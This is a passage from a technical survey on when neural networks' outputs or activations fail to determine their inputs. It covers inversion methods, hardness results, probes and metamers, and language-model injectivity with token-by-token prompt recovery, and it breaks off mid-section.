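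A classifier can be accurate even when its inputs can't be reconstructed from its outputs. On CIFAR-10, an affine classifier reached 89.07% accuracy, close to the 89.73% of an additive one, but its smallest singular value was 1.9 × 10⁻¹² and its reconstruction error was infinite. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues retrained it with a penalty on large changes in the output or the reconstructed input after a small random step. This raised accuracy to 89.47% and the smallest singular value to 0.096, and reduced the reconstruction error to about 0.001. Training took 1.26 times as long. The penalty acts only near the training data, so it does not guarantee a stable inverse elsewhere.

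Later designs limit how much both the network and its inverse can amplify changes in their inputs. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) does this for models that turn one time series into another. It builds them from layers whose forward and inverse maps both have known Lipschitz constants, and derives a bound on the error of the reconstructed input.

### Why no algorithm can choose between preimages

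Suppose two inputs p and q have the same output y. An algorithm that receives only y behaves the same way whether the input was p or q. If the algorithm is deterministic, its answer is at least |p − q|/2 away from one of them, by the triangle inequality. If p and q are equally likely, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can be right more than half the time, however much computing power it uses. Doing better requires other information, such as a ball known to contain the input.

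When the output contains errors, two distant inputs with nearly equal outputs can also be impossible to tell apart. The map (|x|, 0.001x) sends −1 to (1, −0.001) and 1 to (1, 0.001). The observation (1, 0) is 0.001 away from each, so if errors of that size are possible, it fits both inputs equally well.

A separate network trained to reconstruct inputs has the same limit. If it minimises the average squared error, its best reconstruction is the average of the possible inputs, weighted by their probabilities. That average may not be a preimage. For example, if |x| outputs 1, the input was −1 or 1. If both are equally likely, their average is 0, which gives the output 0.

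### What gradient descent returns

A common way to invert a network is to start from some input x and use gradient descent to reduce the mismatch |f(x) − y|², where y is the given output. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines the solution as the set of all inputs that minimise such a mismatch. Each run returns at most one member of that set.

Take the one-input function f(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) and the output −0.4, whose preimages are −0.4, 0.4 and 1.6. With small enough steps, the starting point determines the answer:

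| Starting point | Answer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| above 1 | 1.6 | 0 |

All three answers match the output exactly, so a mismatch of zero shows only that the answer is a preimage. Gradient descent can also fail to find a preimage that exists. Only the input 2.2 gives the output 0.2, but any run that starts below 1 ends at the turning point 0, where the mismatch is 0.04.

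On a piece with a null space, the starting point also fixes the part of the answer that lies along the null directions, because every gradient step is a combination of the rows of J and never moves x along a null direction. For the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ x₁ + x₂ and the output 2, a run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5), but the true input could be another point with the same output, such as (5, −3).

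Image reconstruction therefore usually adds a prior, a preference for some inputs over others. *Hypersolid* (2026) searches for an image whose features point in the same direction as a target's, and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The search starts at 28 × 28 pixels and increases the resolution in stages to 224 × 224. The penalty and the gradual increase in resolution both favour smooth images, even if the original was not smooth.

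*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) inverts features with three priors of increasing strength:

1. Direct optimisation of the pixels uses no image prior.
2. A "deep image prior" optimises the weights of an untrained image generator, whose architecture makes some images easier to produce than others.
3. Guided diffusion uses a model that has already learned from the photographs in ImageNet.

If the three methods produce different images with the same features, the differences come from the priors and the search procedures. The features alone cannot determine which image is closest to the original.

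### Inverting one layer at a time

Gradient descent can get stuck because it searches through all the layers at once. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) instead start from the output and recover the values of one layer at a time, back to the input. At each layer, a linear program finds values that fit the equations and inequalities described earlier.

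The difficulty is that a layer may have many preimages, and the layer before it may be able to produce only some of them. If the linear program returns one that the earlier layer cannot produce, the next step fails even though the whole network has a preimage. The possible inputs may not form a convex set either. Lei and colleagues give the example

G(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z₁ + 2z₂) − ReLU(3z₁ + z₂)).

The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both have output 1, but their midpoint (0, 2) has output 2.

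They prove that deciding whether an output has any preimage at all is NP-complete for networks with four layers. The proof encodes 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to k variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three variables or their negations, and at least one of these must be true. The encoding works as follows:

1. Two layers clip each input to the range from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for true and −1 for false.
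2. Each clause has a neuron that subtracts its three terms and then subtracts 2. If all three are false, its value is 3 − 2 = 1. If any is true and all variables are ±1, the value is at most −1, so ReLU sets it to 0.
3. One output adds up the clause neurons. The other adds up the absolute values of the clipped inputs.

The output (0, k) has a preimage exactly when all the clauses can be true at once. The second coordinate equals k only if every clipped input is 1 or −1, and the first equals 0 only if no clause fails.

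Later work strengthened this result. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) shows that exact inversion of four-layer networks with n inputs can require close to 2ⁿ steps. This bound assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm for general logic problems is much faster than trying every assignment. *MixCon* (2020) shows that even approximate inversion of two-layer networks has no polynomial-time algorithm unless RP = NP, which most researchers doubt. Even for networks with only three neurons per layer, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether most inputs in a certain finite set give output zero is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

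These are worst cases, but Lei and colleagues also identify networks that are easy to invert. They assume that the weights are independent and normally distributed, that each layer has at least 2.1 times as many neurons as the one before, and that the network produced the observed output. About half the neurons in each layer are then active, and each active neuron gives a linear equation, so there are more equations than unknowns. Solving these equations layer by layer recovers the input with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension grows.

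The factor 2.1 leaves little margin in small layers. With 100 inputs and 210 neurons, about 105 neurons are active on average, but the chance that fewer than 100 are active is about 22%. With 1,000 inputs and 2,100 neurons, that chance falls to about 1.4%. The guarantee also applies only to an input chosen independently of the weights. Recovering every possible input from a single random layer requires the larger factor of about 6.7 that Xie evaluated.

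When the output contains errors, Lei and colleagues let each preactivation differ from its observed value by up to δ and minimise δ. A neuron whose output is no larger than the assumed error may be inactive, so its preactivation gets only an upper limit. If enough neurons in each layer are clearly above the error level, the final error is at most (2/c)ᵈ times the output error, where d is the number of layers and the active part of each layer scales a vector's length by at least c. If c = 0.5, each layer can multiply the error by up to 4, and four layers can multiply it by up to 256.

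In experiments on random networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, gradient descent failed in every run with 60 or more inputs. The linear programs succeeded in every run until the number of inputs reached 109, which is close to 125, the average number of active hidden neurons. Lei and colleagues also trained a generator of handwritten digits with 20 inputs, 60 hidden neurons and 784 outputs. Gradient descent usually got stuck, while the linear programs recovered the input accurately most of the time, even from noisy images. The trained weights are not random, but the images usually had 70 to 100 nonzero pixels, more than the 60 hidden values to recover.

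*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) drops the assumption of random weights. Its guarantee relies on the number of nonzero values growing from layer to layer, which depends on the input as well as the network.

### Why reconstructions can still look good

Many image networks lose information along thousands of input directions, yet reconstructions from their features can look convincing. One reason is that real images occupy only a small part of the input space, so most of the other inputs that produce the same features do not look like images.

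Reconstruction is simplest when the input must come from a finite list. Suppose a linear map with random normal weights, scaled to preserve squared distances on average, reduces 784 pixels to 10 numbers. The chance that it shrinks the distance between two given images to less than a tenth of its original value is about 2.5 in a billion. A list of 60,000 images contains 1.8 billion pairs, so we expect only four or five of those distances to shrink that much. Ten numbers are therefore enough to identify almost any image on the list, even with moderate errors. For discrete inputs, *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) suggests choosing the valid input closest to the recovered one.

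A prior can also supply information about the input that the output lacks. Suppose a network outputs only x₁, and all known inputs lie on the curve x₂ = x₁². From the output 1, a method that has learned the curve returns (1, 1), which is correct if the input was on the curve. If the input was (1, 0), the method still returns (1, 1), which gives the same output. The reconstruction looks typical even when the true input was unusual, so we can't detect the error from how typical it looks.

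*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) describes image features as underdetermined and says that restoring an image from them requires generating plausible details. If a photograph's features do not record the text on a sign, a generator may get the general scene right but invent legible text for the sign.

### Reporting candidates and testing them

When several inputs fit an output, a set of candidate reconstructions shows the uncertainty that a single one hides. For one ReLU layer, linear programs can compute the smallest and largest value of each pixel among the images that fit. The layer determines a pixel if this range is narrow, but if it is wide, any single reconstructed value comes from the starting point or the prior.

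Linear programs can also search for a candidate with a different meaning. Behrmann and colleagues used them to find the images resembling a 6 and a 4 that had the same first-layer values as a 3. They chose a target image c and maximised c·x, a simple measure of similarity, over all images x with those first-layer values and pixels between 0 and 1. They started from the test images that activated the fewest neurons, because these were likely to have the largest preimages.

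For deeper networks, repeated runs from different starting points can produce several candidate inputs but may miss others. A generative model can instead sample candidates from a distribution. Perera and colleagues use one network to predict a Gaussian distribution, including its covariance, from the features. A second network turns samples from that distribution into images, using the features at every step. Details that vary between samples are uncertain, but a detail that stays the same may come from either the features or a prior that always fills it in the same way.

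Tests on known inputs can help separate these cases. We pass images through the network, reconstruct them from the outputs and compare the reconstructions with the originals, since comparing only the outputs would miss every collision. The test images should not come from the prior's training data and should include unusual ones, because Glow's failures appeared only on unfamiliar images. If a method gives a 90% range for each pixel, about 90% of the true values should fall inside their ranges. Pairs of images that differ only in the detail of interest, such as the text on a sign, show whether the reconstruction preserves that detail or replaces it with something typical.

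## What do shared outputs mean for interpreting a network?

People often interpret a network by studying what the values in one of its layers, called activations, reveal about the input. The map h from the input to these activations is called a representation. If h sends two inputs to the same activations, nothing computed from the activations alone can tell the inputs apart.

### Which properties a representation determines

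Let g be a property of the input, such as the average brightness of an image or the digit it shows, and let B be a region of inputs. A function d with g(x) = d(h(x)) for every x in B exists exactly when any two inputs in B with the same activations h(x) also have the same value of g.

To prove this, suppose first that d exists and h(x) = h(y). Then g(x) = d(h(x)) = d(h(y)) = g(y). Conversely, suppose g is constant on every preimage. For each activation vector z that h produces on B, let d(z) be the value g takes on the inputs x with h(x) = z. Then d(h(x)) = g(x) for every x in B.

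For example, h(x) = |x| determines x² but not the sign of x. On the region x ≥ 0, it determines every property of x because h is injective there.

### Probes and inverted images

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from activations. If an image of a 3 and an image of a 6 have the same activations, every probe must give the same answer for both, however large the probe is.

A probe can score highly on test data even if the property it predicts varies among inputs that produce the same activations, because the test data may contain no such inputs. For example, if every boat in a dataset is on water, a probe can identify boats from activations that encode only the background, even though a picture of empty sea could produce the same activations.

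A low score is also ambiguous, because the activations may have lost the property, the probe may be too simple to find it, or the input itself may not determine it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. No probe can beat the ceiling on average, since the network computes the activations from the input.

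Garg tested this on networks that combine the results of several studies and infer how much the true effects vary between them. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation was worse.

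The principle also applies to images made by inverting activations. Such an image shows one member of a preimage, so it is reliable evidence only of properties that all members share.

### Explanations that use more than the activations

The principle does not limit explanations that also use the input. A saliency map, for example, shows the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and this gradient can differ between inputs with the same output. The one-input function f from earlier sections equals −0.5 at both −0.5 and 0.5, but its slope is 1 at the first and −1 at the second. Methods that cover part of an image and measure how the output changes are also exempt, because they use the outputs of other inputs. Methods that read several layers are exempt too, because an earlier layer may contain information that a later one has lost.

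These explanations can differ between colliding inputs even though the layers after the collision cannot distinguish them. Different saliency maps for such inputs therefore do not show that the later layers respond to the difference between the inputs.

### Is one network's output a function of another's?

The property g can itself be the output of a second network. Cui and colleagues use this to test whether one network's output determines another's. For continuous networks f₁ and f₂ and a closed, bounded region B, they compute

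p₁₂* = max ‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖ subject to x, y in B and f₁(x) = f₁(y).

The output of f₂ is a function of the output of f₁ on B exactly when p₁₂* = 0. The program has the same constraints as the search for collisions, but it maximises the distance between the outputs of f₂. Setting f₂(x) = x gives the original invertibility test. If a ReLU network computes some property of the input, using that network as f₂ tests whether the output of f₁ determines the property.

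Swapping the networks gives a second number, p₂₁*. If both numbers are zero, each network's output determines the other's, even if neither network is invertible. For example, |x| and 3|x| + 1 determine each other. But |x| does not determine ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), which is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1.

Cui and colleagues applied the test to network A, which they had trained on the Van der Pol oscillator, and network B, a pruned version of A with half the weights set to zero. The program contains two copies of each network, with 64 hidden neurons per copy, and has at most 260 binary variables. On squares centered at the origin, B's output is a function of A's up to radius 3.0820, and A's output is a function of B's up to radius 3.6484.

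They then repeated the test with eight more pruned networks. The first radius was 3.0820 every time, but the second varied:

| Share of weights set to zero | Radius up to which A's output is a function of the pruned network's |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4609, 3.1055 and 3.8555 |
| 50% | 3.6484 (the main pair), 2.6523 and 3.8203 |
| 60% | 3.6328, 3.9727 and 4.5547 |

The first radius is always the same because it is A's own invertibility radius. Inside that square, A's output determines the input, and therefore the output of any other network. On a larger square, A gives some pairs of inputs the same output. The first radius could be larger only if the pruned network also gave the same output to both inputs in each of those pairs, and none of the nine pruned networks does.

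The second radius also shows where the pruned networks have collisions. A is injective on squares up to radius 3.0820, so on those squares A's output can be a function of a pruned network's output only if the pruned network is injective too. Eight of the pruned networks are therefore injective up to that radius, but the ninth is injective only up to 2.6523. The training data covered a square of radius 3, so pruning gave this network collisions within the region it was trained on.

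This experiment checks the method in a case where the first answer can be predicted from A alone. Cui and colleagues leave to future work the harder case of two classifiers, which have far fewer outputs than inputs. The exact test would probably be too strict for classifiers. On a piece where they have Jacobians J₁ and J₂, moving along a null vector of J₁ leaves the first output unchanged, so the test requires the second to stay unchanged too. Every row of J₂ must then be a linear combination of the rows of J₁. Two separately trained classifiers are unlikely to satisfy this exactly, even if they give almost every image the same label.

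### Collisions that change what an image shows

Some collisions are between inputs that mean different things to a human. For example, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing any first-layer value. The nine later hidden layers and the output are therefore also identical, so no probe on any of these layers can identify which digit the image shows. Because the starting images had unusually few active neurons, the example does not show how common such collisions are.

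Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied this problem, known as excessive invariance, in larger networks. To find such collisions directly, they built a classifier in two parts. An invertible network F turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and the classifier uses only the first few as its class scores. They then made collisions as follows:

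1. Run F on two images.
2. Keep the class scores of the first image, and take all the remaining numbers from the second.
3. Apply the inverse of F to the combined list.

The resulting image has exactly the same class scores as the first but looks like the second, both on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks of the time, so the collisions did not come from an unusually poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues also used gradient descent to find approximate collisions of this kind in an ordinary, non-invertible ImageNet classifier.

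They use points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, of radius 1 and 10, to illustrate how an accurate classifier can have this fault. Suppose a classifier ignores the last coordinate and checks whether the length of the vector formed by the other 99 is above or below 5.5. It misclassifies a random point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate's absolute value is greater than about 8.35, which happens with a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁵. Yet we can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, without changing the classifier's output.

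Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not require the class scores to reflect all the evidence for them. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train F to make it fail. On MNIST, the second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the main classifier's stayed at about 0.4%. Mixing in unused numbers from another image then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

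They also added a pixel to each training image whose position indicated the class, and removed it at test time. The new objective reduced the test error from 57% to 35%. The network therefore relied less on the pixel, but still made many mistakes without it.

### Robustness can make decisions too invariant

Two images can also share a decision without having the same class scores. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it ignore meaningful ones. They altered MNIST digits, limiting how much each pixel could change, and asked 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an automatic method changed the label people gave to 37% of 100 images, and editing by hand changed it for 88% of 50 images.

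One of the classifiers they tested came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test images, no change within this limit could alter its correct decision. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered images and only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another, so the classifier was guaranteed to keep the original label even though it was now wrong.

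Other robust classifiers had the same weakness. With a limit of 0.3, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 33% of the automatically altered images whose label had changed, while five robust ones agreed on 0% to 19%. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

These results concern decisions, and the effect on class scores may be the opposite. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and others, who found that with robust networks it is hard to make images that differ in meaning but get nearly equal class scores.

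### Model metamers

In networks too large for an exact search, researchers can look for different inputs that produce nearly the same activations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use gradient descent to adjust random noise until its activations at a chosen layer closely match those of a natural image or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They accept a metamer only if its activations match the original's far better than those of two random examples match each other, and the network assigns it the same class as the original.

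People then sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from two speech networks also became much harder to recognise in the late layers. These results show that the networks give nearly the same activations to inputs that people perceive very differently. The matches are approximate, so they do not prove that exact collisions exist.

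Changes to training can reduce the mismatch. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) helped most in Feather and colleagues' tests. This fits the finding on robust networks' class scores, but no change to training closed the gap with human perception.

Many of these invariances seem to be specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers more often when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable even when they come from late layers. Such a metamer must lie in every network's preimage, so details that only one network ignores can't vary freely.

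A metamer's appearance also depends on the search method used to find it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search that finds images much further from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers. An unrecognisable metamer therefore does not mean that most inputs with similar activations are unrecognisable.

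Metamers also allow an approximate version of Cui and colleagues' test between networks. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image networks from 15 families to predict people's brain responses to photographs. For each family, they made images that gave nearly the same predictions as a photograph, then checked whether the other families' predictions changed.

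On their scale, an error of 0 means identical predictions, and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within a family and 0.413 between families, so changes that had little or no effect on one family's predictions often had a considerable effect on another's. As in the pruning experiment, the result depended on the direction of the comparison. Cui and colleagues' test finds the largest difference over a whole region, whereas Ono and colleagues take the average error across 9,000 generated images. Their method can show that one family's predictions do not determine another's, but a small average error does not prove that they do.

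### When a collision does no harm

Shared outputs can be desirable. A digit classifier, for example, should give the same answer when a 3 moves slightly to the left. Behrmann and colleagues note that discarding uninformative directions can be crucial for such tasks.

Shen and Dong (2025), in *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks*, use a statistical criterion to separate harmless losses of information from harmful ones. A representation is sufficient for predicting a label if the label has the same probabilities given the activations as given the full input. Every injective representation is sufficient, but so are many non-injective ones. For example, if the label depends only on whether x is positive, ReLU(x) is sufficient, although it sends every negative input to zero. More generally, if the inputs fall into separate regions and the label probabilities are constant within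 each, a layer can merge all the inputs in a region without losing information about the label, as long as inputs from different regions get different outputs.

Sufficiency is the constant-on-preimages principle applied to label probabilities, except that it ignores sets of inputs with probability zero, so it depends on which inputs occur. A representation can be sufficient for ordinary handwritten digits and still have harmful collisions among altered ones, which may never occur in the data. Those collisions matter if the network will ever receive such inputs, for example from an attacker.

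### Information that is present but unused

An injective representation contains all the information in the input, but the network may not use all of it. In the invertible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues, some of the numbers the network computes have no effect on the decision by design. With standard training, the class scores gave the wrong MNIST digit for 0.39% of test images, while a separate classifier that saw only the unused numbers was wrong for 0.34%.

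The same can happen in networks that nobody designed this way. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model chose the wrong answer. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still found the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Amnesic probing does this by removing the information that a probe relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the original amnesic probing experiments, which found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task.

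Another method, patching, replaces some activations with those from a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

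### Information that is hard to read

Injectivity guarantees that some function can compute each property of the input from the activations, but that function may be complicated. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. A linear probe, which separates "yes" from "no" with a straight line, can get at most three of the four cases right. Two inputs can also have activations so similar that slight noise hides the difference.

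Arbitrarily complicated readers create the opposite problem, because they can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a map that locates each of the algorithm's variables in the activations. They then copy one variable's value from the activations for one input into those for another, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

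Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under assumptions that include injective hidden layers. Injectivity matters because activations that determine the input also determine every variable an algorithm could compute from it. In their experiments on language models with random weights, the maps reached 100% accuracy on a grammatical task the models could not perform.

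We therefore learn little about how a network works from a perfect match of this kind unless the map is simple. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may be more informative than the match. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

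## Do these results carry over to language models?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which turn each token into a vector and update the vectors layer by layer. The vector at each position, called a hidden state, depends only on the tokens up to that position. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position.

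*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, different prompts have different last hidden states, both at initialisation and after training. This holds even though parts of a transformer discard information when they act on arbitrary vectors.

### A finite set of inputs

This does not contradict the dimension argument, because prompts do not fill an open region. They are like the finite list of images. A random linear map to ten numbers gives every image on that list a different output with probability one, even though every open region contains different images that the map sends to the same output.

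In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, a 20-token prompt enters the first layer as 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, while the final hidden state at the last token has only 768. If the 15,360 numbers could vary freely, every open region would contain different inputs that produce the same hidden state. But each position can take only one of 50,257 token vectors, so the possible 20-token prompts form a finite set of isolated points.

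### Why almost all weights separate all prompts

The proof treats the last hidden state r(s; θ) of a prompt s as a function of the weights θ:

1. **The function is real-analytic.** Near every point, it equals a convergent power series in the weights. Matrix products, exponentials and the usual smooth activation functions all have this property, and so do their combinations.
2. **Collisions are all or almost nothing.** For two prompts s and t, let h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)|². A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single choice of weights that separates s and t therefore rules out the first case.
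3. **Such weights exist.** If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switch off all the layers, so that the last state is just the token's vector plus a vector for its position, and choose these to differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, let one attention head carry information from the first difference to the last position.
4. **There are finitely many pairs.** The weights that make any pair collide still have volume zero in total, so random initial weights avoid them with probability one.
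5. **Training preserves this.** A gradient step maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It could create collisions with positive probability only if it squeezed a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

For the last step, Nikolaou and colleagues examine the Jacobian of the update with respect to the weights. Its determinant is also real-analytic, and at θ = 0 it equals

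(1 − η²|w|²)ᵈ,

where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target distribution. Since |w| < 1, this is positive for any η between 0 and 1. The determinant is therefore zero only on a set of volume zero, which rules out the squeezing. The argument applies to any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

### What changes with ReLU

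ReLU is not real-analytic, because no power series matches it on both sides of 0. The activation function GELU is, and is defined as GELU(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A single GELU neuron with weight θ gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only when θ = 0 or θ ≈ −0.51. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for both inputs whenever θ ≤ 0, which has probability one half if θ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.

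The same happens in a wider layer. If it has m ReLU neurons without biases and all 2m weights are negative, every neuron is inactive at the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer maps both to zero. With independent mean-zero normal weights, this has probability 1/4ᵐ, or 1/64 for three neurons. A slight change to the weights does not remove the collision. So a random ReLU layer can fail to be injective with positive probability even on two inputs.

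A transformer is better protected than a plain ReLU network, because each block adds the result of its feed-forward layer to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If every ReLU in that layer is inactive, the state passes through with only a constant added. The proof can also be adapted to ReLU. If we fix which neurons are active for each of the two prompts, the last states are real-analytic in the weights. The weights from step 3 still separate the prompts, since they set the feed-forward layers to zero. So for each activation pattern, the set of weights that cause a collision has volume zero, and since there are finitely many patterns, the full set of such weights does too. The training step works the same way, because the determinant at θ = 0 is the same for every pattern.

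In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer. The extension does not formally cover ReLU, though von Strauss suggests that a different mathematical framework could. The ReLU case rarely arises in current language models. All 18 model families and versions that Nikolaou and colleagues list use analytic activations.

### Repeated tokens and other assumptions

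Most of the remaining assumptions are mild: hidden states have at least four dimensions, each block has at least one attention head, and the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density. The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral instead use rotary encodings, which affect only how strongly positions attend to each other.

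This difference can produce exact collisions. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it can see. If a model uses rotary encodings and the prompt consists only of one token repeated, those vectors are all equal in the first layer, so their average is the same whatever the attention weights and however many times the token appears. The states leaving the layer are then equal too, and the same argument applies to every later layer. A token written once and the same token written twice therefore have the same last hidden state, whatever the model's parameters. A special token at the start of every prompt generally prevents this by adding a different vector to the average.

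Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for such cases. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights, or almost all weights separate every pair. This version also covers smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates, which can merge different weight settings.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six models or model families: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no such pair in any layer. The smallest distances for four of the models were:

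| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a final-layer minimum of 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral, so the exact values are uncertain, but all are far above the threshold. The closest pairs were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

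The researchers then tested difficult cases by taking the ten prompts with the closest last states, adding every possible next token to each, and comparing the results. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3-1B. These tests show that collisions are not common among ordinary prompts or their one-token extensions. They cannot establish injectivity on all prompts, since GPT-2 alone has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts.

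### Finite precision

The theorem assumes that weights and hidden states are real numbers, but computers store them with a limited number of bits, so rounding can make different states equal. Some long prompts must share exactly the same last state, because there are more long prompts than possible states. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. Its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives roughly 17 bits per token, so prompts outnumber possible last states beyond about 7,700 tokens, or about 3,900 tokens at 16 bits per number. Both lengths are far below the roughly 128,000 tokens the model accepts. The count alone is not enough to find any of the colliding prompts, and they may look nothing like normal text.

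Whether rounding causes collisions among ordinary prompts depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models with 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distances between hidden states grew by factors of 1.5 to 5.2. Rounding the weights changes the model, but its hidden states can still take finely spaced values. Rounding the hidden states merges nearby ones. Von Strauss did this for Llama 3 and Qwen models, using prompts sampled from film reviews and web text, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers.

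To measure near-collisions, von Strauss divides the distance between two last states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. The reciprocal of the smallest ratio is the inverse Lipschitz constant on the set of prompts. Von Strauss estimates the lowest 1% of ratios from 50,000 random pairs, so the smallest ratio could be much lower.

These ratios fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which von Strauss interprets as a move towards practical non-invertibility. Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. Two random 512-token texts differ in many more positions than two 16-token texts, so the ratio falls even if their states stay equally far apart. Distances between nearest neighbours, relative to the size of the states, were fairly stable across prompt lengths.

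### Recovering a prompt token by token

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt matches the observed hidden states, but not that anyone can find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, can find it from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token fixed and looks for the second, and so on.

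With GPT-2's vocabulary, SIPIT recovers a 20-token prompt in at most about a million checks, instead of searching through 10⁹⁴ prompts. It uses gradients to try promising tokens first. It also tolerates errors in the observed states, as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took about 65 minutes. *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, an earlier gradient method designed to find approximate prompts, recovered none. In Llama and Mistral models with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It also recovered 100-token prompts exactly, including random sequences, so it did not depend on the text being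 predictable.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower search on GPT-2 Small, again with the final-layer states at all positions. For each position, they optimised a vector that need not correspond to any token until its hidden state matched the observed one. Only then did they check the nearest tokens. They used ten-token prompts and three settings:

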